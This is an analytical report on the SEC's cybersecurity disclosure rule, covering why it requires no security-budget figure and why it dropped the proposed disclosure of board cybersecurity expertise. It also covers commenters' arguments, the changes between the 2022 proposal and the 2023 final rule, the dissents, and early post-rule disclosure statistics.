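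The objection that the rule would push companies into the same practices is hard to reconcile with the objection that it would help attackers find weak companies. If companies adopt recovery plans because they have to report on them, attackers will find fewer companies without one. If companies change only their wording, neither attackers nor investors will learn much from the filings. Both objections could still hold for different companies, but the rule is unlikely to expose many weak companies if it also pushes most of them into the same practices.

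Some commenters thought the disclosures would not be worth reading. A committee of the American Bar Association predicted that a detailed list of items would lead companies to write boilerplate, and the New York Stock Exchange predicted that filings would be overly detailed and of little use to investors.

### Requests for measurements

Other commenters wanted more than the SEC had proposed. The SEC reported that Bitsight, Kovrr and SecurityScorecard asked it to require companies to quantify their exposure to cyber risk through independent assessments. All three sell security ratings or risk models, so they stood to gain customers from this requirement.

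An exposure estimate combines the likelihood of different losses with their size. If a company has a 5% chance each year of a $200 million loss and a 20% chance of a $20 million loss, its expected annual loss is $14 million ($10 million plus $4 million). The estimate doesn't measure spending, so one company with that exposure might spend $5 million a year on security and another $50 million. An investor with both the exposure and the budget could at least ask whether the spending was proportionate to the risk, but the three companies are on record as asking only for the exposure.

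Safe Security, which also sells risk-measurement software, made a more modest request. It wanted companies to explain how they quantify their risk, which would mean describing a process. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a policy institute, urged the SEC to set measurable benchmarks for companies' security systems. The SEC noted that the institute did not say what the benchmarks should be, so it is unclear whether they would have included spending or staffing.

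Most of the remaining requests were for companies to disclose more about their processes. Better Markets and BuildingCyberSecurity.org wanted companies to disclose whether a third party had audited their security programmes. SandboxAQ wanted them to say whether they used the NIST framework. Tenable wanted them to say whether they assess their risks continuously or only from time to time, and to describe the types of services they buy from outside providers.

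In their comments on incident reporting, PwC and two academics, Rajgopal and Sharpe, recommended that companies disclose the assets, intellectual property and business they lose in an incident. The lack of any recorded request for security budgets is more noticeable because these commenters were willing to ask for other financial information that companies would find uncomfortable to disclose.

### Budgets, resources and staff

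The Chamber of Commerce, the Internet Security Alliance and the NACD all mention budgets, resources and staff in their letters, mostly when discussing the burden of regulation or giving general advice to boards.

| Subject | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Internet Security Alliance | NACD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budgets | Fragmented disclosure rules split companies' risk-management budgets | Boards should make sure that security has an adequate budget; overlapping rules eat into state and local security budgets | Fewer security chiefs now see compliance as a way to win a sufficient budget |
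| Resources | Overlapping rules strain companies' limited resources | Almost every organisation is short of security resources, and attackers know it | Boards should give the head of security the necessary resources |
| Staff | The US has about 598,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs | The US is short of at least 300,000 qualified people | A company must have proper staffing and funding to reduce cyber risk |

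No commenter in the three letters asked for a security budget or warned against publishing one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted the proposed element on financial planning and capital allocation in full but did not specifically object to it. The most detailed dollar figures in its letter are estimates of what the rule would cost each company in the first year, from $38,690 to $69,151. The SEC replied that it could not check these estimates because the Chamber had not explained them in its letter.

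The NACD came closest to asking for a resource disclosure. When the SEC asked what else companies should disclose, the association recommended a statement assuring shareholders that the board plays a role in "ensuring adequate company investment in cybersecurity". It also wanted companies to affirm that the board gives the head of security the necessary resources and reporting lines. It recommended both statements only if the SEC protected companies from liability for making them.

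That condition makes sense because, after a serious breach, shareholders could sue and argue that the investment had plainly been inadequate. Reporting an amount would carry less of this risk, because a company that says it spent $45 million only has to show that it did. But investors would then have to decide for themselves whether $45 million was enough. Under the association's recommendation, the board would decide, and companies with very different budgets could make the same statement.

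The Internet Security Alliance suggested that companies disclose the "costs of cyber" instead of their policies, by which it meant the cost of cyber incidents, not spending on defence. Investors could compare this cost across companies in the same industry and see whether it was rising or falling, and the alliance thought it would give attackers nothing useful. A leading critic of the rule therefore considered at least one kind of dollar figure safer to publish than a description of policies.

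The alliance also wrote that investors learn little about a company's actual risk from a checklist of policies. It thought they would learn more from how the company assesses its risk, decides how much risk to accept and allocates resources. This again concerns how a company allocates resources rather than the amount, much like the SEC's own element on capital allocation.

Commenters objected to revealing resources only by implication, if at all. The Energy Infrastructure Council's argument that attackers look for unsophisticated programmes could easily extend to companies with unusually small budgets. The Internet Security Alliance warned that attackers who learn of an unresolved incident will "smell blood in the water" and launch further attacks while the victim's security staff are overstretched. The proposal contained no budget requirement, but many of the 27 objectors would probably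 have opposed one on similar grounds. However, the alliance also believed that attackers already assume nearly every organisation is short of resources.

The SEC's summary does not cover every point in the more than 150 comment letters, so one of them may contain a request for spending figures. If so, the SEC did not consider the request important enough to include, although it included one commenter's suggestion that companies disclose whether they use encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

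## The dropped proposal on directors' cybersecurity expertise

Commenters said little about publishing security budgets but argued at length about disclosing directors' cybersecurity expertise. The SEC proposed the expertise disclosure in March 2022 as Item 407(j) of Regulation S-K and dropped it in July 2023.

### What Item 407(j) would have required

The proposal would have required a company to name any directors who had cybersecurity expertise and to describe that expertise in full. The company would have had to include this information in its annual report and in its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they vote on directors.

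The SEC listed criteria for companies to consider rather than defining expertise, because it thought the term could cover many kinds of experience and skills. The criteria included work experience in the field, for example as a security auditor or incident response manager; a degree or certification in it; and other relevant knowledge, such as a background in security policy. These criteria were loose enough that two companies could have reached opposite conclusions about the same person.

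Item 407(j) would not have required any company to appoint a cybersecurity expert to its board. A company without one would not have had to say so, although investors would probably have guessed it when the company named no expert.

The proposal also included a safe harbour, a provision that protects people from liability. Being named as having cybersecurity expertise would not have made a director an "expert" under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over false statements in documents that companies use to sell securities. It also would not have added to that director's duties or reduced those of the other directors.

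According to JD Supra's *Proposed SEC Cybersecurity Rules*, this was the same protection that audit committee financial experts already had. Congress created the disclosure about those experts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It concerns the board committee that oversees a company's accounts, and it is stricter than Item 407(j) would have been:

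| | Audit committee financial expert | Proposed Item 407(j) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | An act of Congress | The SEC's own proposal |
| Meaning of "expert" | Five required attributes, including an understanding of accounting principles and internal controls | No definition, only criteria to consider |
| Company with no expert | Must say so and explain why | Could stay silent |
| Effect on the named director's liability | None | None |

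In a random sample of 1,000 proxy statements, *Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2026) found that every company disclosed a financial expert on its board, but fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise. The disclosure rule is not the only reason every company had a financial expert, because the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq separately require listed companies to have someone with financial expertise on the audit committee.

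### The case for telling investors

Lowry and colleagues found that 83 of 191 comment letters discussed the item. Of these, 27 were in favour, 48 were against and eight made other comments. The supporters included the seven senators, whose own bill was closer to the Sarbanes-Oxley model because it would have required a company without a cybersecurity expert on its board to explain why.

The Council of Institutional Investors (2022), whose member funds managed about $4 trillion, argued that shareholders need information about directors' cybersecurity expertise to vote on them. In its view, directors have to make sure that a company gives cyber risk adequate resources and competent managers, which requires them to understand management's strategy, identify weaknesses and support reasonable investment in protecting important data. By this reasoning, an expert director is partly a safeguard against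 underspending, which shareholders otherwise have little way to detect.

CalPERS (2022) wrote that it had supported bills requiring disclosure of directors' cybersecurity expertise since 2017. It holds boards ultimately responsible for how companies deal with risk, and it wants directors who understand the risks well enough to ask questions about them. PRI, the investor network, said only that directors' expertise is a useful starting point for assessing a company's approach to cybersecurity.

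The NACD supported naming experts as long as the SEC kept the safe harbour. Because few directors had worked as technologists, it also wanted companies to report which directors had taken courses in overseeing cyber risk. The NACD had an interest in this because it provides director education. It opposed making companies admit that they had no expert, since attackers might see that as a sign of weakness. It also wrote that strong oversight can make up for a board's lack of expertise, because directors can consult outsiders, but that an expert cannot make up for poor oversight. An opponent of the item could have used the same argument to say that investors would learn more from a description of the oversight.

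### The case against

The SEC cites 35 letters in which commenters argued that cybersecurity is not fundamentally different from other risks that directors assess without specialist knowledge. The American Bar Association wrote that directors need "broad-based skills in risk and management oversight". Deloitte added that boards are small, so a company may be unable to recruit a specialist for every critical subject. The parcel company's directors, for example, have to judge fuel contracts, labour disputes and acquisitions as well as cybersecurity.

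Many commenters thought there were too few cybersecurity experts for every board to have one. Morrison (2022), in *Benchmarking Cyber Expertise on the Board of Directors*, reported a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that 86 of 4,621 directors of S&P 500 companies, or less than 2%, had relevant experience from the previous ten years. Companies could look for candidates among security chiefs, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that researchers considered only 14% of those at the 1,000 largest US public companies, or about 140 people, to be potential directors. The New York Stock Exchange noted that 7,848 companies had filed on domestic forms in 2020, and it expected smaller ones to lose the competition for experts.

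A shortage of cybersecurity experts would have been a problem only if the disclosure requirement pushed companies to appoint them, since a company that could not find one would still have complied with the rule. Opponents expected the requirement to have that effect. PPG Industries, which makes paints and coatings, warned that investors could come to expect an expert on every board, and objected to a "de facto" governance requirement. The New York Stock Exchange thought investors might wrongly conclude that a company without an expert did not care about cybersecurity. Even Federated Hermes, an investment manager, asked the SEC to confirm that the proposal did not oblige companies to appoint anyone.

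Six letters raised the danger that hostile states might put the named directors under surveillance or that hackers might try to embarrass them. The journalist David Strom (2023) wrote that people who admitted to meeting the criteria would "paint a target on their backs" and take the blame for later attacks. The Council of Institutional Investors doubted that naming experts would deter them from serving, given the demand for their skills and the safe harbour. The safe harbour would have protected them from lawsuits but not from hackers. However, proxy statements already describe directors' careers, so an attacker could usually find a former security chief on a board anyway.

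The law firm Wilson Sonsini raised the objection most directly related to budgets. According to the SEC's summary, it argued that companies might hire expert directors at the expense of their cybersecurity defences. If a new director cost $300,000 a year, the fee would equal 0.6% of the parcel company's $50 million security budget, but a fifth of a $1.5 million budget, enough to pay for one or two analysts. The effect would probably have been modest at most companies, though, because smaller companies usually pay directors less and the money need not come out of the security budget.

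Some commenters suggested disclosures that would put less pressure on board appointments. They proposed that companies could identify the outside experts their boards rely on, report how often the board meets with the security chief, or list the training their directors have had.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee also asked the agency to reconsider Item 407(j), although the committee supported the proposed disclosures on risk management and governance. Groups representing investors were therefore divided on whether investors needed this information.

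### Why the SEC dropped it

In the adopting release, the SEC wrote that companies design and run their cybersecurity largely at the management level. It was persuaded that directors with broad skills in risk management and strategy often oversee this work effectively without technical expertise, as they do with other complex subjects.

The SEC also agreed that directors' expertise may not be material for every registrant. It thought investors could make sound decisions from what companies would disclose under Item 106 about their processes and governance. A company that considered board expertise necessary would probably mention it there.

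The SEC summarised the warnings about scarce experts, hackers and pressure to hire, but did not cite any of them as a reason for its decision. The materiality argument does not fully explain the decision either, because the SEC could have kept the item and limited it to companies for which the information was material. The SEC's view that generalist directors can oversee cybersecurity was probably more important.

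Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw, who supported the final rule, called the new disclosure of managers' expertise an important first step. She said in a statement that the SEC should continue to consider disclosure of board members' expertise.

In July 2025, Digital Directors Network (2025) and nine other organisations petitioned the SEC to bring back Item 407(j) as drafted. They wrote that the proposal's opponents lacked deep applied knowledge of cybersecurity, although the opponents included Microsoft. The lead petitioner trains and certifies directors, and several of the others sell security products or services, so they could expect to benefit from demand for experts.

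### Whether expert directors prevent breaches

The petitioners also wrote that board expertise is proven to reduce cybersecurity risk. The evidence is weaker than they claimed, and much of what they cite comes from interviews by Lowry and colleagues, who did not measure breaches.

Lowry and colleagues interviewed 20 directors and 18 executives and consultants who advise boards on cybersecurity. They concluded that oversight by directors without cybersecurity expertise is often mostly symbolic, even when those directors work hard and do the same things as expert directors. Such directors tend to ask the security chief superficial questions such as "How are we doing?", and some depend on the security chief to teach them how to oversee cybersecurity. One executive described taking a published list of ten questions boards should ask and giving the directors the answers before they asked. In another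 case, an expert director's questions revealed that the security chief's approach was out of date, and the company replaced the chief.

Cybersecurity experts were the most convinced that boards need experts, and they stand to gain if companies hire more of them. The researchers had also written to the SEC in support of Item 407(j). But security chiefs were among those who said that executives can filter what inexpert boards hear, which is unflattering to their own profession. The interviews are fairly good evidence that experts ask harder questions, but they don't show how many breaches those questions prevent.

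In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 75% of 160 directors agreed that their board understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it effectively. Of the 158 who answered another question, only 27% thought their board would benefit from recruiting an expert, while 37% disagreed. These answers are consistent with Lowry and colleagues' finding that inexpert directors don't notice what they are missing, but boards that did know enough would give the same answers.

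Formal qualifications are rare even among directors who serve on cybersecurity committees. Harvard Business Review (2026) described a study of 239 such directors at 62 companies. One director had formal education in cybersecurity, and five had completed training or certifications.

*The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* examined breaches at Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. It found that a chief executive's background in IT and the board's ties to technology companies reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger firms compared with smaller ones. This supports Item 407(j) only indirectly, because a director who also sits on a software company's board may know little about security, and the item would have covered small companies too.

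Some companies also recruit experts after a breach or because they expect to be attacked, so a simple comparison could show more breaches at companies with expert directors even if the experts were preventing some.

### From expertise to budgets

The SEC never connected the dispute over Item 407(j) to the disclosure of security budgets, so any lesson for budgets is an inference. Expertise is a resource that companies can buy, like software or analysts' time. If naming expert directors would pressure other companies to recruit one, publishing budgets would pressure companies with small budgets to spend more. Suppose the parcel company reported $50 million and a rival of the same size reported $80 million. Shareholders and insurers would want the parcel company to explain the difference, even if it only had fewer old systems to protect.

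Both sides of the debate expected this sort of pressure. Digital Directors Network believed that most companies would have responded to Item 407(j) by adding experts, and welcomed the prospect. In *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, Peirce (2023) extended her 2022 objection to cover spending, arguing that even the slimmer final rule could lead companies to spend money on conformity instead of defence. The same concern came up in December 2025, when the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance on AI disclosures. According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), a commissioner warned that asking about board oversight of AI, "if any", could encourage companies to set up an unnecessary oversight function.

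Companies could respond more easily to pressure over a security budget than to pressure over directors' expertise. They can't quickly appoint a qualified director, but they can raise the reported budget by including network upgrades they would have bought anyway. Some of the pressure would therefore change how companies account for spending without improving their defences. A budget figure would also avoid the objection about directors' personal safety, since it names nobody.

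One of the SEC's stated reasons for dropping Item 407(j) was that directors' cybersecurity expertise may not be material for all registrants. The SEC could have said the same of security budgets. The parcel company's $50 million, for example, is well under 1% of its revenue. The SEC's reason about management would not count against a budget requirement, because managers propose and spend the security budget.

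## What the SEC adopted in July 2023 and the reasons it gave

On 26 July 2023, the commissioners adopted a final rule that left out several proposed disclosures, including Item 407(j). The SEC estimated that its cuts to Item 106 would reduce the average time a company needed to prepare the annual disclosure from 15 hours to 10. Mitchell (2023), in *SEC holds firm on essential elements of new cyber rule*, reported that the rule stayed close to the 2022 proposal. That is fair for incident reports, which kept their four-business-day deadline, but the SEC dropped four of the eight proposed elements on risk management and strategy.

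### What changed in Item 106

| Subject | Proposed in March 2022 | Adopted in July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the company describes | Policies and procedures, if any, for identifying and managing cybersecurity threats | Processes, if any, for assessing, identifying and managing material risks from those threats |
| Types of risk | A list that included fraud, extortion and theft of intellectual property | No list |
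| Risk assessment | Whether the company has a programme, with a description | Whether and how its processes form part of its overall risk management |
| Assessors, consultants and auditors | Whether it uses them | Unchanged |
| Service providers | Whether it has policies for overseeing their risks, including how security affects its choice of provider and its contracts | Whether it has processes to oversee and identify material risks from them |
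| Prevention and detection | Whether it does this work | Dropped |
| Recovery plans | Whether it has them | Dropped |
| Lessons of past incidents | Whether they led to changes | Dropped |
| Effects on the company | Whether risks and incidents have affected it or are likely to, and how | Kept, but only for material effects |
| Strategy, financial planning and capital allocation | Whether and how it considers cybersecurity risks | Dropped |
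| Board oversight | Who is responsible, how the board learns about the risks and how often it discusses them | A description of the oversight, any responsible committee and how it learns about the risks |
| Board strategy and financial oversight | Whether and how the board considers cybersecurity risks | Dropped |
| Managers | Who is responsible, their expertise and how they keep track of incidents | Kept, but only for material risks |
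| Chief information security officer | Whether the company has one, to whom that person reports and with what expertise | Dropped as a separate element |
| Managers' reports to the board | Whether and how often they report | Whether they report |

The SEC chose "processes" over "policies and procedures" partly to keep operational details out of filings and partly because the older phrase suggests formal documents, which not every company has. Commenters had disagreed about whether companies without written policies must say so, and the new word let the SEC avoid deciding. The SEC replied that investors could work it out. If a company lists cybersecurity as a material risk elsewhere in its report but describes no process for managing it, investors can conclude that it has none. That is harder for investors than reading a plain admission, and the SEC had itself complained that investors had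 to piece earlier disclosures together.

Some of the cuts matter less than they appear to in the table. A company that names its responsible managers will usually reveal whether it has a chief information security officer, which is why the SEC dropped the separate requirement to say so. A company that explains how its board learns about cybersecurity may well mention quarterly briefings, even though the final rule doesn't require it to say how often the board discusses the subject.

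Item 106's lists of topics are also open-ended. A company must describe its processes "in sufficient detail for a reasonable investor to understand those processes", and the SEC wrote that companies should add any other information investors need to understand them. If one part-time employee does all of a company's security work, the company could hardly meet that standard without saying so. Item 106 may therefore lead a few companies to disclose something about their resources, but only if their descriptions of their processes would otherwise mislead readers.

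The SEC limited several requirements to material risks or effects, but not the description of the board's oversight. It reasoned that a board's decision to oversee a risk is material in itself, whereas managers deal with many matters that are not material. A company's decision to double its security budget could also show investors how seriously it takes the risk, but the SEC did not discuss whether its reasoning might extend to spending.

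### The missing element on capital allocation

The SEC explained most of its cuts to the proposed list of risk management disclosures. It dropped the elements on prevention, recovery plans and past incidents because commenters had objected to the level of detail. It gave no such explanation for dropping the element on strategy, financial planning and capital allocation, which appeared in its summary of the proposal but not in the final list.

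The most likely explanation is that the SEC generally wanted a shorter and less prescriptive rule. Fear of attackers is less likely, because a criminal group would gain little from learning, for example, that a finance committee ranks funding requests each autumn. The SEC also removed the element on how directors consider cybersecurity in their "financial oversight". It at least recorded that removal, as part of making the governance disclosures less granular.

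Item 106(b)(2) of the final rule requires a company to describe whether cybersecurity risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to, "including its business strategy, results of operations, or financial condition". The reference to business strategy more likely comes from the proposed element on effects, which already mentioned strategy, than from the proposed element on capital allocation.

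Item 106(b)(2) also covers different decisions from the dropped element. If the parcel company gives up a planned online marketplace because it cannot protect the customer data, and the marketplace was a material part of its strategy, the company would have to explain this under Item 106(b)(2). But if it turns down its security chief's request for $20 million and buys vans instead, it would ordinarily not have to mention that. The dropped element would at least have led the company to describe how it makes such choices.

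### What changed in incident reports

The SEC removed financial planning from Item 106 but gave financial effects more weight in incident reports. Item 1.05 now focuses on an incident's material impact, including on the company's finances. The SEC dropped proposed requirements to say whether an incident is continuing, whether anyone took or altered data, and whether the company has fixed the problem. Inside Cybersecurity quotes Gensler as saying that the proposal would have required additional details that were "not explicitly limited by materiality". A company may still have to disclose a data theft, but only if the theft is material.

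The SEC made this change because it agreed that some details could help attackers. It also made a formal instruction of its earlier assurance that companies need not publish technical details that would hamper their response. But it refused to let companies delay reporting an attack until they had contained it. It accepted that a report might tip off the attackers and decided that investors' need for timely information justified the risk.

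The delay for national security or public safety was new. The Attorney General can postpone a report for up to 30 days, and then for another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days if the risk to national security continues. After that, the company would need an SEC order to delay the report further.

The SEC also softened the instruction on how quickly companies must decide whether an incident is material, from "as soon as reasonably practicable" to "without unreasonable delay". Companies must now provide missing information by amending the original Form 8-K rather than in quarterly and annual reports. They no longer have to check whether unrelated small incidents have become material when added together.

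Some commenters wanted companies to report an incident only if it crossed a numerical threshold, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC declined because an incident can be material without crossing one, for example if it badly damages a company's reputation. Although this is a good reason to reject a threshold for reporting, it doesn't justify leaving numbers out of the reports.

### Stated and inferred reasons for having no budget figure

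The SEC gave no reason for not requiring companies to disclose their security budgets, but it explained why it rejected or narrowed other disclosures. Five of the reasons in this table come from those explanations, and the last three are inferences.

| Possible reason | Status | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No suitable metric | Stated about risk metrics | Commenters had not identified any that the SEC thought appropriate to require |
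| Help for attackers | Stated about operational details and the names and services of outside security firms | These could make a company more vulnerable |
| Informing investors without influencing companies | Stated about the whole rule | Commenters had called the proposal prescriptive |
| Not material for every company | Stated about directors' expertise | Investors could rely on the rest of Item 106 |
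| Lower burdens | Stated about the cuts in general and about keeping Item 106 out of registration statements | The SEC wanted to reduce the cost of compliance |
| Pressure to spend | Inferred | Investors could rank companies by their budgets |
| Legal exposure | Inferred | Companies can face lawsuits over misleading figures in their annual reports |
| No agreed definition | Inferred | The SEC declined to define "cybersecurity" |

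The SEC's statement about metrics is the closest it came to explaining why it didn't require a budget figure. It was not persuaded that "risk quantification or other quantifiable metrics" should be mandatory, and those words are broad enough to include spending. But the SEC was responding to requests for exposure estimates and security benchmarks. Commenters had little reason to suggest a spending figure because the SEC had not asked about one, so their failure to name a suitable metric is weak evidence that none existed.

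The SEC let companies choose whether to publish metrics, which is hard to reconcile with its own argument for a mandatory rule. In its economic analysis, it wrote that companies without set topics to cover may disclose only the strongest aspects of their cybersecurity. They could be just as selective with metrics. The parcel company, for example, could report a 20% increase in its security budget one year and leave out a 40% cut in another.

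The security argument also applies poorly to a budget, because one annual total contains no operational detail. Attackers might look for companies with unusually small budgets, but the SEC accepted a similar risk when it required companies to describe their processes, including weak ones.

Materiality does not fully explain why the SEC dropped Item 407(j) or why the rule does not require a budget figure. The SEC could have added a materiality limit, as it did in several parts of Item 106.

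The SEC assumed that companies would do three-quarters of the work on Item 106 themselves and pay outsiders $600 an hour for the rest, so outside fees for a ten-hour disclosure would be $1,500. The added burden of disclosing a security budget as well would depend on how a company keeps its accounts. A company that already tracks security as a separate budget line could report the total at very little cost. At other companies, accountants would have to decide how much of the cost of a new computer network, for example, counts as security spending.

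That problem is probably the best practical argument against requiring a spending figure. The SEC declined to define "cybersecurity" because the industry had not settled on an exact definition and any definition could soon become outdated. It wanted each company to interpret the word according to its own practice. This works reasonably well for descriptions, but if the parcel company counted a $12 million network upgrade as security spending and its rival did not, their budgets would not be comparable. The SEC could have defined security spending for this disclosure, but it would probably have needed a new proposal to do so.

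The legal argument is weaker. Investors can sue over misleading statements in annual reports, so a loosely defined budget figure would carry some risk. After a breach, shareholders might compare a falling budget with the company's confident description of its defences. But a budget figure would carry less risk than the assurance of adequate investment that the NACD suggested, and companies already publish many figures that require judgement.

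The remaining reason is that the SEC did not want to influence how companies manage the risk, which it said had been its position since the proposal. Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC division that reviews company filings, made similar remarks, according to CIO Dive. He said companies could decide for themselves how to address cybersecurity threats, but investors needed comparable disclosures to judge how successfully they were doing so. Published budgets would be easy to compare, and this would put pressure on companies with small ones. The SEC never made this argument against requiring budgets, but it follows naturally from its stated aim.

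### The spending the SEC expected

But the SEC expected Item 106 to influence companies too, which weakens that explanation. It repeated its 2022 prediction that some would put more resources into security, which it said was not the rule's purpose, and counted the extra spending as an indirect cost.

The SEC again expected competition for investors to create this pressure, and it wrote that customers might also favour companies that protect their data. It also thought that a company's share price might fall if investors found its processes weak. In 2022 it had suggested that such companies could also face a higher cost of capital, meaning that investors would demand a higher return for funding them. It withdrew this suggestion in 2023, reasoning that cyberattacks mostly hit companies individually, so weak defences would lower investors' estimates of a company's future earnings without exposing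 it more to market-wide movements.

On either account, a company that looks weak has a financial reason to look stronger. The parcel company could spend $3 million on better monitoring, or $30,000 on lawyers to describe its existing monitoring more impressively. Investors might not be able to tell from its annual report which it had done. If the company had to publish its security spending, investors would at least see whether that spending had gone up, though not whether the money had been spent well.

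The rule also did not give the SEC a way to check its prediction. The SEC wrote that the size of these indirect effects depends on factors outside the disclosures and is difficult to assess. It lacked the data to put a dollar value on the main benefits, which were more accurate share prices and lower search costs for investors.

The SEC also never weighed the costs and benefits of requiring a spending figure. The adopting release's section on alternatives covers three options: letting companies report incidents on their websites, letting them wait for their quarterly or annual reports, and exempting smaller companies. All three would have given investors less information, or given it later or in a less convenient place. The section includes no option that would have added to Item 106's requirements.

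### Numbers for market risk

The SEC was willing to make companies quantify some risks. Since 1997 it has required figures for market risk, the danger of losses from changes in interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and similar prices. In 2023 it cited this rule as an example of its authority over risk disclosure.

The measures include value at risk and sensitivity analysis. If a company reports a one-day value at risk of $4 million at 95% confidence, it expects to lose more than $4 million on about one trading day in 20. A sensitivity analysis might show that a 10% rise in fuel prices would cost the parcel company $12 million. Companies give these figures only to the extent that they are material, and they also describe the risk in words.

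Cyber risk is much harder to quantify than fuel-price risk. A company can estimate its exposure to fuel prices from decades of market data, but it has no comparable record of ransomware losses, and attackers change their methods when defences improve. The SEC therefore had some grounds for requiring numbers on fuel-price risk but not on cyber risk.

But this difficulty is mainly a reason not to require estimates of exposure, like those the security-rating companies had requested. A security budget records what a company has spent or plans to spend, so once someone has decided what to include, it is easier to calculate than value at risk, which estimates future losses. The 1997 rule is also an imperfect precedent for a budget requirement, because it covers how much a company could lose, not what it spends to protect itself.

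### The challenge to the SEC's authority

Three commenters (the National Retail Federation, the trading firm Virtu Financial and an association of drilling contractors) argued that the SEC had no authority to regulate cybersecurity disclosure. According to the SEC, they argued in part that the laws it had cited did not authorise the rule, and that it had not shown the rule was necessary to achieve those laws' goals.

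The commenters also made two constitutional arguments. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress cannot give an agency its power to make law without also giving it a principle to follow.

The SEC replied that Congress had deliberately given it broad powers. The Securities Act of 1933 lists information that companies must provide when they offer securities, and lets the agency require other information that is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives it similar power over annual reports and other regular filings. The SEC also quoted a 1979 appeals court decision that found Congress had relied on the agency's discretion instead of "casting disclosure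 rules in stone".

The SEC then pointed to 90 years of practice. The first registration form, issued in 1933, required companies to list the states where they owned property, although the statute did not mention this. The SEC added MD&A in 1980 and a formal requirement for risk factors in 1982. It answered the non-delegation argument by writing that Congress had set the public interest and the protection of investors as the principle. It did not discuss the major questions doctrine separately.

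The National Retail Federation argued that the SEC could require only information closely related to a company's value and financial condition. The SEC answered that material risks are related to a company's value and that, in any case, Congress had not imposed this limit. The federation also accused the SEC of trying to take charge of the country's cybersecurity. The SEC responded that the rule left companies to decide whether and how far to manage the risk.

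Lack of authority is therefore a poor explanation for why the SEC did not require companies to disclose their security budgets. Under its own broad view of its authority, the SEC could have required this if it judged the figures useful enough to investors. Even under the federation's view, a company's spending figure is arguably closer to its financial condition than a description of its committees is.

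### The vote and the dissents

The Associated Press (2023) reported that the vote was 3–2. Gensler, Crenshaw and Jaime Lizárraga voted for the rule, and according to Mitchell, both Republican commissioners, Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against it. In his statement, Lizarraga (2023) credited Senator Jack Reed and said the rule would advance goals similar to those of Reed's 2015 cybersecurity disclosure bill.

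Peirce wrote that she could have supported a rule that guided companies in disclosing material risks and incidents. She objected that the majority had abandoned financial materiality, the idea that companies should disclose what matters to an investor interested in returns, without setting another clear limit on the SEC's power. She thought the adopted rule looked like a compliance checklist that the SEC was not qualified to write. She predicted that the agency would be increasingly tempted to micromanage public companies once it could see how every one of them handled cybersecurity.

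To support her claim that companies would conform, Peirce cited a comment letter describing research by Musaib Ashraf. He found that after the 2011 staff guidance, companies' cybersecurity risk factors became less distinctive and closer to the SEC's own wording. He also found that shareholders learned more from distinctive risk factors. His findings are evidence that companies copy the language of guidance, but not that they copy one another's defences. The SEC thought Item 106 required enough specific detail to limit boilerplate.

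Peirce also warned that attackers would learn from incident reports when a company had discovered the attack and how much financial damage it expected, which could help them decide how large a ransom to demand. Her concern is reasonable, and the SEC was willing to require some financial information despite the risk that criminals would use it.

Uyeda asked why cybersecurity deserved more disclosure than other risks. Companies would have to tell investors which managers handle cybersecurity and provide the equivalent of their résumés, but they had no such duty for product development, competition or supply chains, which he thought probably affected share prices more. He wrote that the SEC had given no reasoned basis for the difference, which would make the rule "arbitrary and capricious", the ground on which courts often strike down agency rules.

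A budget requirement for cybersecurity alone would have been open to the same objection, though singling out one type of spending is not unusual. US accounting standards already require companies to report their total research and development expense, for instance, but not what they spend on managing their supply chains.

Uyeda also criticised the rule for requiring predictions in incident reports. A company must describe the reasonably likely impact of an incident, but a company that reports a large acquisition on Form 8-K does not have to forecast its effects. He also found it strange that a delay for national security can normally last at most 120 days, when other SEC rules protect classified information without a time limit.

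Both dissenters thought the SEC had underestimated the costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had put them at up to $523 million in the first year and $308 million a year after that. The SEC replied that this was probably far too high, because 73% of companies filing on domestic forms already disclosed something about cybersecurity and the SEC had narrowed its proposal. It estimated about $16 million a year in fees for outside professionals. Peirce expected the direct costs to be higher.

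The disagreement mattered legally because a rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year counts as a "major rule". The government's regulatory review office had designated this rule not major, and Uyeda called that finding "not credible or supportable". The paperwork alone probably would not cost $100 million. The SEC estimated that it would take about 92,000 hours a year, which would come to about $55 million even at $600 an hour.

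The paperwork estimate leaves out what companies spend on improving their security because of the rule. If the rule led the about 7,300 companies that file on domestic forms to spend an average of $13,700 more a year on security, the total would reach $100 million. The SEC had predicted that some companies would spend more, but without spending figures, neither it nor its critics could easily find out how much.

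## What companies have reported under the rule since December 2023

Companies began reporting incidents under Item 1.05 in December 2023. The first annual reports covered by Item 106 followed in early 2024, with the new disclosures in Item 1C of Form 10-K. At large companies, this section usually identifies an oversight committee and a security chief and mentions outside assessors. Published surveys mostly count these features, so they don't reliably show how many companies volunteer a security budget or headcount.

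### What large companies describe

The accounting firm EY has figures for the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, from both before and after the rule:

| What companies disclosed | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chief information security officer briefs the board | 9% | 16% | 28% | 70% |
| Anything about how often managers report to the board | 34% | 46% | 70% | 95% |
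| That managers report at least once a year or once a quarter | 13% | 18% | 44% | 57% |
| Alignment with an outside security framework or standard | 2% | 4% | 20% | 57% |
| Efforts to reduce cybersecurity risk, such as processes and systems | 85% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

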